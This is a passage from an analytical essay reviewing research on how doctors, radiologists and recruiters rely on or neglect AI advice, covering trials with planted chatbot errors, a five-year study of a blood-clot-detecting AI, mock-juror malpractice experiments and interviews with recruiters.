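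The average also understates the effect of the wrong advice, because both groups had sound advice for three of the cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, they must have differed by about 28 points on the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice affected only the participants who read it, the difference among them was about 40 points.

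The conditions in this study should have helped informed professionals stay in charge. Nobody made the doctors open the recommendations or counted how often they disagreed with them. The doctors had learned to evaluate a model's output and could check it against other references. If flawed advice still lowered their scores, it could easily impair the judgment of untrained doctors on a busy ward.

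The trial did not test the course itself, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done worse, or they might have done better if 20 hours of learning to use a tool makes people readier to rely on it. The doctors had grounds for consulting ChatGPT. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the same team's earlier trial of 60 doctors with similar training, in which those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without scored 42.6%.

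### Lost help and active harm

The 2025 trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference is harder to interpret than it looks. Some doctors given flawed advice may have dropped a correct idea because the chatbot contradicted it. But the other doctors were shown correct answers to those three cases, so a doctor who spotted every planted error and then worked alone would still probably score lower than they did.

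In the earlier trial, access to the language model raised scores by 27.5 points after adjustment. Losing that benefit in three of six cases would lower scores by about 14 points, which is the entire difference, even if no one deferred to a wrong answer. The close match is partly luck, since scores in the two trials were at quite different levels. Still, the 14 points can't all be attributed to overreliance.

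*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives better evidence of active harm because it recorded the doctors' own answers first. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 written questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could revise their own answer. In 48 cases the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, and the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%).

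Doctors abandoned their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one passage supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. So these doctors were checking, but the check misled them, because a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without proving it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomize the quality of the sources, so doctors who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously.

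### The same mistake from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source, so the Pakistani trial does not isolate a bias towards machines. A wrong note from a senior colleague, or a wrong paragraph in a textbook, might have lowered the doctors' scores just as much. Their objection is to the name "automation bias", which implies that doctors become less vigilant because the advice comes from a machine, and not to the finding that the chatbot's errors did harm.

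*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors respond differently to the same wrong advice about chest X-rays when told it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The study included 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in it. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients with the help of written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the doctors were told it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

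Wrong advice made both the radiologists and the other doctors much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the label.

The radiologists did, however, rate the advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI. They still relied on it about as much as their colleagues relied on advice they believed came from a human. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought.

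A later study with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave doctors only correct advice, so it can't show how the label affects whether doctors accept mistakes. The doctors were more accurate when the advice was labeled as AI, and they rated the two sources about equally. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment with a chatbot's diagnoses, which come with paragraphs of fluent reasoning. Jones and colleagues' work with volunteers suggests that such reasoning persuades people whether or not they think a machine wrote it.

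The objection affects how a hospital should respond more than how large the problem is. If doctors trust advice too readily in general, warnings about AI may do little, and habits such as deciding on a diagnosis before asking for a second opinion may help more. A chatbot can also repeat one mistake to thousands of doctors, far more than a misinformed colleague could reach.

### A traffic light beside the advice

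Qazi's team next tried giving doctors information about the chatbot's accuracy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and optional recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, meant to set realistic expectations, and an accuracy rating for each case with a traffic-light colour. The researchers averaged each rating across three language models from different families.

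Doctors who saw the prompts scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be trivial or about as large as the harm in the first trial.

The overall score doesn't show how the prompts affected doctors' acceptance of wrong advice and of right advice separately. If the gain came entirely from the three flawed cases, doctors scored about 15 points higher on each of them. But doctors could also have grown suspicious of all the advice, gaining 20 points on the flawed cases and losing 5 on the sound ones, and the average would be much the same. That suspicion would raise scores in a trial where half the advice is wrong, but it would do harm in a clinic where nearly all of it is right.

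A doctor who rejects ChatGPT's diagnosis because three other models have turned the light red is still deferring to software. That may be sensible, and it may work better than asking a tired person to be vigilant, but it moves effective authority to the panel of models and to whoever sets the colours. How useful the panel is depends on its models not sharing ChatGPT's mistakes. They probably catch errors that a researcher has written into a recommendation more easily than errors that language models tend to share.

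Explanations have worked less well as a remedy. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Chanda's result with citations fits this pattern. Adding explanations or citations makes advice more persuasive, which helps only if the effect is smaller when the advice is wrong.

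### Doctors alone, AI alone and the two together

Whether deference is a mistake depends on how good the advice usually is, which studies with planted errors can't show. Several recent studies compared doctors with and without unaltered AI advice, and also tested the AI alone. Two used general diagnostic cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave doctors access to GPT-4, while *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GPT customised to compare its own view with the clinician's. Others used harder specialist cases. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used complex kidney cases, and *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues,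 2026) covered 40 rare conditions that affect bones, joints or muscles.

| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | about 16 points above the doctors |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Li and colleagues, senior doctors | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% |
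| Li and colleagues, mid-career doctors | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90% |

Each row uses different scoring, so scores can be compared within a row but not between rows. The 87.5% for Chanda's AI is calculated from the counts in the study. Goh's two-point difference could easily be zero, and in Everett's trial the gap between the assisted doctors and the AI alone could be chance. The doctors in the studies by Li and Chanda answered the same questions twice, so some of their improvement may come from reconsidering their answers. But in every row, doctors did at least as well with AI advice as without it, and the AI alone did better than the doctors it advised.

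Larger reviews have found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They did better than either alone when the human was stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) revisits these experiments and notes that displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation did not account for the differences between studies.

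In medicine, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies in 2025. According to Qian's *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026), they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who considered the two in sequence. Everett's trial found no significant difference between getting the AI's opinion first and getting it second, so the best order is still unclear.

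### How overriding a better system lowers accuracy

It may seem odd that a doctor with access to a better diagnostician should do worse than the diagnostician. The counts from Chanda and colleagues show how it happens. Of the 736 answers, the ones that matter are those where either the doctor or the AI was right at first, but not both:

| First answers | Cases | Doctor's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
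| AI right, doctor wrong | 171 | 110 |
| AI wrong, doctor right | 48 | 31 |
| Total | 219 | 141 |

A doctor who copied the AI every time would have been right in 171 of these 219 cases. The doctors decided case by case whether to follow it and were right in 141. They got 31 cases right by resisting wrong advice, but got 61 wrong by resisting correct advice.

The general condition is simple. Among cases where exactly one of the two is right, let q be the share in which it is the AI. Let a be the share of right advice that the doctor accepts, and r the share of wrong advice that the doctor rejects. Always following the AI gives an accuracy of q in these cases, while choosing gives

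q × a + (1 − q) × r

and this is higher than q only if

r / (1 − a) > q / (1 − q).

Doctors' overrides do more good than harm only if the ratio of their rejection rate for wrong advice to their rejection rate for right advice exceeds the odds that the AI is right. The doctors in Chanda's study rejected 64.6% of wrong advice and 35.7% of right advice, a ratio of 1.8. The odds that the AI was right were 171 to 48, or about 3.6. The doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but their ratio needed to be about twice as high.

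This threshold rises quickly as systems improve. If the AI were right in 95% of such disagreements, a doctor would have to be 19 times likelier to reject wrong advice than right advice. The doctors' knowledge was still useful. Someone who always picked correctly between the doctor's and the AI's first answers would have been right 94% of the time, well above either alone. But nobody has given doctors a reliable way to know when to pick their own answer.

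The same problem was more extreme among kidney specialists. Bentegeac and colleagues studied 97 participants, three-quarters of them nephrologists, and those in the AI group gave their own diagnoses before seeing GPT-5's. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right. The doctor adopted the correct suggestion in 85 of these cases and did not in the other 93. Only one of 69 diagnoses that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion, although these 69 seem to include many cases where GPT-5 was also right. This is automation neglect, and it caused far more errors among these doctors than overreliance did. The benefit of the AI did not differ detectably with the doctors' experience or their reported confidence in AI.

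Doctors' descriptions of their habits fit this behaviour quite well. Bentegeac and colleagues cite an interview study by Kerman and colleagues whose title quotes a physician saying, "I double checked it with my own knowledge." Such checking is prudent as long as the doctor has the relevant knowledge. In the kidney trial, doctors in the AI group got only about a quarter of their first diagnoses right, so when they checked GPT-5 against those diagnoses, they often rejected the better answer.

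Part of the contrast may arise because the kidney specialists answered before seeing any advice, while the Pakistani doctors could apparently read it before forming a view. The AI's error rate also matters. If doctors behave as Chanda's did, and the AI errs equally often on cases they get right and cases they get wrong on their own, they gain from the advice as long as it is wrong less than about 43% of the time. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors made it wrong 50% of the time. Relying on the advice can therefore look dangerous in that trial and still be a good habit with an unaltered chatbot.

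### From written cases to patients

In a vignette, the doctor and the AI get the same neatly written facts. At a bedside, the doctor can notice that a patient looks worse than the blood tests suggest, or ask a question that nobody thought to write down. Overriding the AI because of such information is different from doing so on a hunch about a written case, and it could easily meet the condition above. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine, in which the models beat humans in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons. The models won less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of the studies tested older models, but the evidence that AI diagnoses better than doctors is much stronger for written cases than for patients in clinics.

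In a real conversation, the doctor can also influence the chatbot. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports simulations with 61 published cases and models from eight families, in which the AI saw a clinician's reasoning before giving its own. Expert reasoning raised the share of cases in which the AI listed the correct final diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading reasoning lowered it significantly in 14 of the 21 model variants. The share of simulations in which the AI and the clinician had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. When a chatbot agrees with a doctor who has already told it what they suspect, it may be repeating the doctor's view, and an auditor could easily mistake the agreement for deference by the doctor.

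Trials with patients are only beginning. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a trial at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, where health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescriptions for over half of their patients and said they were very satisfied with the model's advice. At least in those clinics, what staff said about the AI was consistent with how they used its advice.

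## Radiologists over five years with an AI that flags blood clots

Hospitals have used AI to read scans for long enough that researchers can study how doctors' behaviour changes over the years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 chest scans read by 389 radiologists at eight sites of a large academic health system. The scans date from 2012 to 2024, and the sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. Doctors ordered every scan to check for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. More than 30% of patients with such a clot die without treatment, compared with fewer than 10% of those treated. The usual treatment, blood thinners, can cause dangerous bleeding, so a false alarm can also harm a patient.

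### The alert on the screen

A radiologist looking for a clot examines hundreds of cross-sectional images per scan. The AI classifies each scan as clot or no clot. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey mark. The radiologist who signs the report has formal authority over the diagnosis and can disregard either result.

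A scan's place in the queue seems to have mattered little. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so the AI served mostly as a second opinion during the reading.

When the AI flagged a clot, radiologists diagnosed one 84% of the time. When it found none, they agreed 97% of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this to mean that radiologists accept an all-clear more readily than an alarm. But a gap like this would appear even if radiologists never saw the AI's results, because only about 10% of scans show a clot. Suppose a radiologist and an AI read scans separately and make unrelated mistakes, and each detects 90% of clots and correctly clears 98% of the other scans. The radiologist would then agree with 97% of the AI's all-clears and 75% of its flags. The real 84% is higher than 75%, but that could be because the same clots are easy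 for both to detect.

### From 30% of flags rejected to 12%

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags. By the second year, they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in only 2 to 3% of the scans the AI had cleared.

Radiologists may have learned over many cases that the flags were usually right, which could explain this decline. Automation bias could produce the same decline if radiologists got used to the orange alert and examined the images less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues raise both possibilities, and add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. Some of the decline may also have occurred without individual radiologists changing, since sites joined at different times, radiologists came and went, and the developer improved the interface.

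Even radiologists who learn from experience could come to defer to the AI too much, because they are more likely to hear about wrongly rejecting a flag than wrongly accepting one. They may learn of a wrong rejection when the patient returns with a clot, but they will probably never learn of a wrong acceptance, since the patient takes blood thinners, has no clot and seems to have recovered.

The share of scans with a diagnosed clot offers a rough check on whether radiologists were accepting false alarms. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans. If radiologists had simply begun to accept another 18 of every 100 flags, the share with a diagnosed clot should have risen by about 1.9 percentage points. It was 10.11% before the AI and 10.25% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance, and the monthly figures show no visible change during or after the rollout. The AI may have raised fewer false alarms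 over time, or an increase may have been hidden by changes in the mix of patients, such as the rise in the share of scans from emergency departments from 56% to 75%. Still, the figures are evidence against radiologists having accepted large numbers of false alarms. They also suggest that the AI changed few diagnoses overall, though gains and losses may have cancelled out.

### How many flags a radiologist should reject

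Whether 12% is too few rejections depends on how often the flags are right. That depends on the tool's *sensitivity* (the share of clots it detects), its *specificity* (the share of clot-free scans it clears) and how common clots are:

share of flags that are right = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

As an illustration, take 1,000 patients of whom 15% have a clot, and two tools of different quality:

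| | Less accurate tool | More accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Specificity | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Correct flags | 132 | 140 |
| False alarms | 119 | 17 |
| Share of flags that are right | 53% | 89% |
| Flags rejected at a rate of 12% | 30 | 19 |

In a hospital with the less accurate tool, a rejection rate of 12% is far too low and would be serious overreliance. Even if all 30 rejected flags were false alarms, radiologists would still diagnose clots in 89 people who had none. In a hospital with the more accurate tool, 12% is about right and would be good judgement.

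The less accurate tool's figures are averages from a review of clot-detecting AI that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite. The researchers don't report how accurate the AI in the hospitals they studied was against an independent standard. If the radiologists' diagnoses are treated as correct, the AI detected 85% of clots and cleared 98% of scans without clots, and 84% of its flags were correct. But this measure is circular, because radiologists who accepted every false alarm would make all the AI's flags look correct.

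The diagnosis rate from before the AI arrived gives a less circular estimate, since no radiologist could have been deferring then. If 10.1% of patients had a clot, the AI detected 88% of them and it flagged 10.7% of scans, then the share of its flags that were right was

0.101 × 0.88 / 0.107 = 83%.

If the AI's sensitivity was between 0.80 and 0.97, about 76% to 92% of its flags were correct, and a radiologist who knew the truth would have rejected the other 8% to 24%. By this standard, the 30% rejected in the first year looks too high and the 12% rejected later looks reasonable, which favours learning over automation bias as the explanation. The estimate assumes that clots were about as common after the rollout as before it, and that radiologists' earlier diagnoses were about right. It also doesn't show whether radiologists rejected the right flags.

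How often radiologists should reject an AI's flags can vary widely between clot detectors. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* reports on a tool that raised only two false alarms in 3,316 patients. It missed 23 clots, while the radiologists' reports missed 60. If radiologists rejected 12% of that tool's flags, almost all of those rejections would be mistakes. The tool in *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* made 43 errors, 36 of them false alarms, including one where it mistook lymph nodes for a clot. Radiologists alone made 29 errors, and radiologists and AI together made seven, so the radiologists in that study must have caught most of the false alarms.

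### Patients who came back for another scan

Follow-up scans might show whether radiologists had been right to reject a flag. Of 35,896 patients whose initial scan the AI had analysed, 1,375 had another within 30 days. Among those whose first flag the radiologist had rejected, both the radiologist and the AI read the second scan as clear in 65% and as showing a clot in 31%.

These percentages fit a group of only about 26 patients, of whom 17 had a clear second scan and eight had a clot. The 17 clear scans support the radiologists' decision. The eight clots suggest that some rejections were wrong, although a new clot may have formed between the scans. Doctors order second scans for patients who worry them, so these 26 probably had clots more often than the roughly 600 patients whose flags radiologists rejected. The AI's result was also available during the second reading, so that reading was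 not an independent check.

Radiologists also sometimes diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. On 54% of the follow-up scans in these cases, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues read this as a sign that some of the original diagnoses were uncertain. But these patients had presumably received blood thinners, and some of the clots may have dissolved.

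Follow-up scans are even less reliable for checking the flags that radiologists accepted, the cases that matter most for automation bias, because treatment can clear a clot. A month later, a patient whose clot has gone can have the same clear scan as a patient who never had one. The follow-up figures also combine all the years, so they can't show whether radiologists' rejections became more accurate as they became rarer.

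### Who rejected flags, and when

The averages hide large differences between radiologists. The 95th percentile of rejection rates was about 65% of flags in the first year, about 30% in the second and about 50% by the fifth. The median fell from about 20% to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the partial rebound at the 95th percentile may reflect a period of too much deference followed by more independent judgement.

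Small numbers probably account for much of this spread. Of the 169 radiologists with AI results, the half who read the fewest scans read 1,920 in total and averaged two or three flags each over the whole period. A radiologist with two flags can only have a rejection rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. Small numbers also make a median of zero less alarming. A radiologist who reads the median number of scans sees about seven flags a year, and one who rejects 12% of flags in the long run has a 41% chance of rejecting none in a given year.

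Neither experience nor the number of scans read made a clear difference to how often radiologists rejected the AI's flags. Women rejected fewer flags than men (11.6% against 18.0%). That gap was statistically significant, but the study can't show whether it made their diagnoses better or worse. Radiologists also rejected fewer flags at night than during the day (15.4% against 18.5%), as they would if tiredness led them to defer, but this difference could be chance.

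The software also recorded how often radiologists hovered over the image that had triggered an alert before they signed their report. The researchers divided 153 radiologists into four groups by this measure of engagement:

| Share of alerts hovered over | Agreement with flags |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 80.9% |
| 17.8% | 87.7% |
| 26.3% | 90.9% |
| 44.5% | 80.8% |

Radiologists who hovered least may have ignored the alerts and relied on their own reading, while those who hovered most may have examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it. Those in between, who agreed with the AI most, may have looked at the alerts enough to use them but not enough to find fault with them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the pattern, and each group has fewer than 40 people. Hovering is also an imperfect sign of checking, since a radiologist who has already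 spotted the clot doesn't need to look at the AI's picture of it.

### More scans per radiologist, and the death rate

After the AI arrived, each radiologist read nearly twice as many of these scans per month (10.4, up from 5.3). But the health system was also ordering more scans, and fewer radiologists were reading them (187 after the rollout, compared with 309 in the longer period before it), so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that radiologists were relying on the AI to get through more work. Ten scans a month is also a small part of most radiologists' work, so the figure is weak evidence of how rushed they were.

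The AI did not make diagnosis faster. The average time from ordering a scan to a diagnosis went from 3.57 to 3.72 hours overall, and from 3.23 to 3.61 hours for patients with a clot. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) reports a similar result from a Yale study of 484 emergency patients with serious clots, in which reporting time, time to treatment and length of stay did not change significantly after a hospital introduced AI alerts.

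Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13% of patients, which is too large a rise to put down to chance, while deaths within a year went from 11.71% to 11.84%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as unchanged, which is true only of the one-year figure. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency patients, either of which could have raised the death rate, so these raw figures are not good evidence that the AI caused harm or that it was harmless. The researchers plan to compare patients who happened to get different radiologists, which should give a clearer answer.

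### An experiment in which radiologists gave AI too little weight

The hospital records contain radiologists' final judgements but no unaided ones to compare them with. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected unaided judgements in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability of various conditions. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both, and sometimes neither. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

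The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. It did move their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. The clinical history, which the AI did not use, improved their accuracy, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues looked at the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without AI, and estimated how much weight they gave to each source:

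log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. A person who combined the two sources correctly would have b and d both equal to 1, provided the measure of the AI's evidence counts only what it adds to the person's own. The radiologists showed automation neglect, with a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance of disease, and the AI provides independent evidence with a strength of nine. The correct estimate is 50%, but a radiologist with these weights would reach about 20%.

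Neglect alone would still have left the radiologists better off with the AI, because a small move in the right direction is better than none. But they also made the mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it came from the X-ray they had just read. Suppose a radiologist notices a suspicious shadow, and the AI then gives a 30% chance of disease. If the disease is usually rarer than that, 30% seems like another reason to worry. But the AI's estimate already reflects the shadow and is still only 30%, so it may be a reason to worry less. In the experiment, the AI's advice helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

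The radiologists expressed more trust in the AI than their estimates showed. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in clinical practice. The students who kept following an adviser they had rated as unreliable showed the reverse pattern. A bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the AI's effect.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals would do best to give most cases to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to both together. This holds only while radiologists keep making these mistakes, which the researchers suggest training might correct.

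### Why the experiment and the hospitals differ

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Radiologists can agree with 84% of flags while giving the AI little weight, because they can see most of the clots for themselves. The 30% rejection rate in the first year may have been automation neglect. The hospital radiologists had years to become familiar with the AI, whereas Agarwal's had only instructions, 50 example cases and a few sessions.

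The advice also took different forms. Agarwal's radiologists received a list of probabilities, while those in the hospitals got a yes-or-no answer with a picture showing where to look. A radiologist can check a location much more easily than a number. The yes-or-no format alone may not matter much, though, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in an experiment where the AI gave recommendations without probabilities.

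Radiologists can also defer far too much in an experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. As in the trial of doctors given wrong diagnoses by a chatbot, part of each gap comes from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. But the result for inexperienced radiologists is hard to explain without considerable overreliance. Radiologists do not seem to have a fixed tendency to trust AI too much or too little, and a run of correct suggestions may be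 enough to change how they treat the next one.

None of these experiments had a patient who could be harmed or a radiologist who could be sued. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether a habit of legal caution could explain their results. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, whereas radiologists who feared missing something might have let the AI only raise them. They might be less willing to lower their estimates in a hospital.

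### Blame for a missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors to see how the public would judge a radiologist who disagreed with an AI. NEJM AI published the experiment in 2025, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. Participants read about two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed a cancer in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI.

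| What participants learned about the brain bleed | Found the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| The AI detected it | 72.9% |
| No mention of AI | about 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about a third |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the AI's answer changed the verdict of nearly a quarter of participants. Bernstein and colleagues conclude from the two cases that jurors judge radiologists more harshly for missing something that an AI found. Compared with the version that didn't mention AI, contradicting a correct AI raised the share who found the radiologist liable by about 17 percentage points. Agreeing with a mistaken AI lowered it by only about six, which could be chance with groups of this size.

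Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and so see no excuse for contradicting it. Participants did become more lenient when they were told its error rate, possibly because if an AI's all-clears are seldom wrong, a bleed it missed must have been hard to see, which makes the radiologist's mistake easier to forgive.

Such verdicts give radiologists a reason to accept a flag they doubt. Suppose a radiologist cares only about blame and thinks there is a probability p that the flag is right. Let R be the penalty for wrongly rejecting a flag and F the penalty for wrongly accepting one. Rejecting is the safer choice only if

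p × R < (1 − p) × F, or p < F / (F + R).

If, for illustration, F is a tenth of R, the radiologist should reject a flag only when the chance that it is right is below about 9%. A radiologist who is 85% sure that a flag is a false alarm would still be safer accepting it. Some of this caution is also good for patients, because missing a bleed or a clot can be far worse than treating one that isn't there. The law does harm when it leads radiologists to accept flags they would reject if they were thinking only of the patient.

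Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, as saying that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. Patients would also suffer if a radiologist passed a doubtful clot on for treatment. In hospital records, agreeing with AI because of this incentive would look the same as automation bias.

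Malpractice law better explains why radiologists in the blood-clot study rejected few of the AI's flags than why they rejected fewer over time. In the first year, when they rejected 30% of flags, they could already be sued for missing a clot. Liability could explain the drop to 12% only if radiologists or their employers became more aware of the legal risk of contradicting the AI, and nobody has measured whether they did.

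### Reading the scan once or twice

The same team then tested whether a radiologist could disagree with an AI with less legal risk. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in final form in Nature Health in March 2026, reports an experiment with 282 participants. In the imagined case, a 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors gave the patient t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and makes bleeding worse, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage.

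When the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result in view, 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it, 53% did. This is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment who blamed a radiologist with no AI, so an unaided first reading may remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI. The researchers did not test why. Participants may have seen two readings as a sign of care, even though the radiologist reached the same wrong answer both times.

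Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice would take longer but reduce legal liability when a radiologist misses something. Reading twice would also give hospitals a record of radiologists' unaided judgement, which the blood-clot study lacked.

### What mock jurors leave out

Mock jurors read a short description and decide without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. In a real trial, an expert could explain that radiologists reject false alarms every week, which might reduce the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. A lawyer could show the jury the AI's heat map over the bleed that the radiologist missed, which might increase it. Most malpractice cases settle, as Penn State notes, so these verdicts would matter mainly by shaping what lawyers expect a jury to do. They don't show how likely a patient is to sue, or whether radiologists know how jurors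 think and change their diagnoses because of it.

These experiments also covered only missed disease. None of the cases involved a radiologist who followed a false alarm and harmed a healthy patient, for instance by diagnosing a clot that wasn't there and causing a fatal bleed with blood thinners. Without such a case, nobody can estimate F in the formula above. If jurors punished that mistake as severely as a missed bleed, the legal pressure to accept every flag would largely disappear.

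Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes earlier experiments by Tobia and colleagues in which potential jurors were "surprisingly favorable" to doctors' use of AI in precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the individual patient. If jurors view AI use in reading scans the same way, a radiologist who acts on a false alarm has less to fear from them than one who dismisses a correct alert. Similarly, a judge may attract less blame for a bail decision that matched the official recommendation.

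## Recruiters who say the final decision is theirs

A radiologist who doubts an AI's flag can check the scan, which the software doesn't alter. Recruiters often have no such independent evidence, because AI may have written the job description, found the candidates and summarised the interviews. Employers still describe hiring as a human decision. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review.

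*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) examines how recruiters see their own role when they use AI in hiring. The researchers sought people who used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in hiring, and interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. The participants worked in eight sectors, including technology, healthcare and publishing, and each described their work for about an hour.

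### What recruiters said about their authority

Participants overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One recruiter with 13 years' experience said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" A director of recruitment with 27 years' experience said his organisation did not use AI for any "real decisions". Participants described the AI's role as clerical, calling it a filter, a transcript or a source of helpful tips.

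The same recruiters described relying heavily on AI. The one who called her screening tool a filter also said she didn't need to double-check the applicants it removed. Another used an AI agent, a program that carries out a whole task by itself, to screen résumés. She said she could "almost blindly" give interviews to the 15% of applicants it approved. She still felt in control, because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it to.

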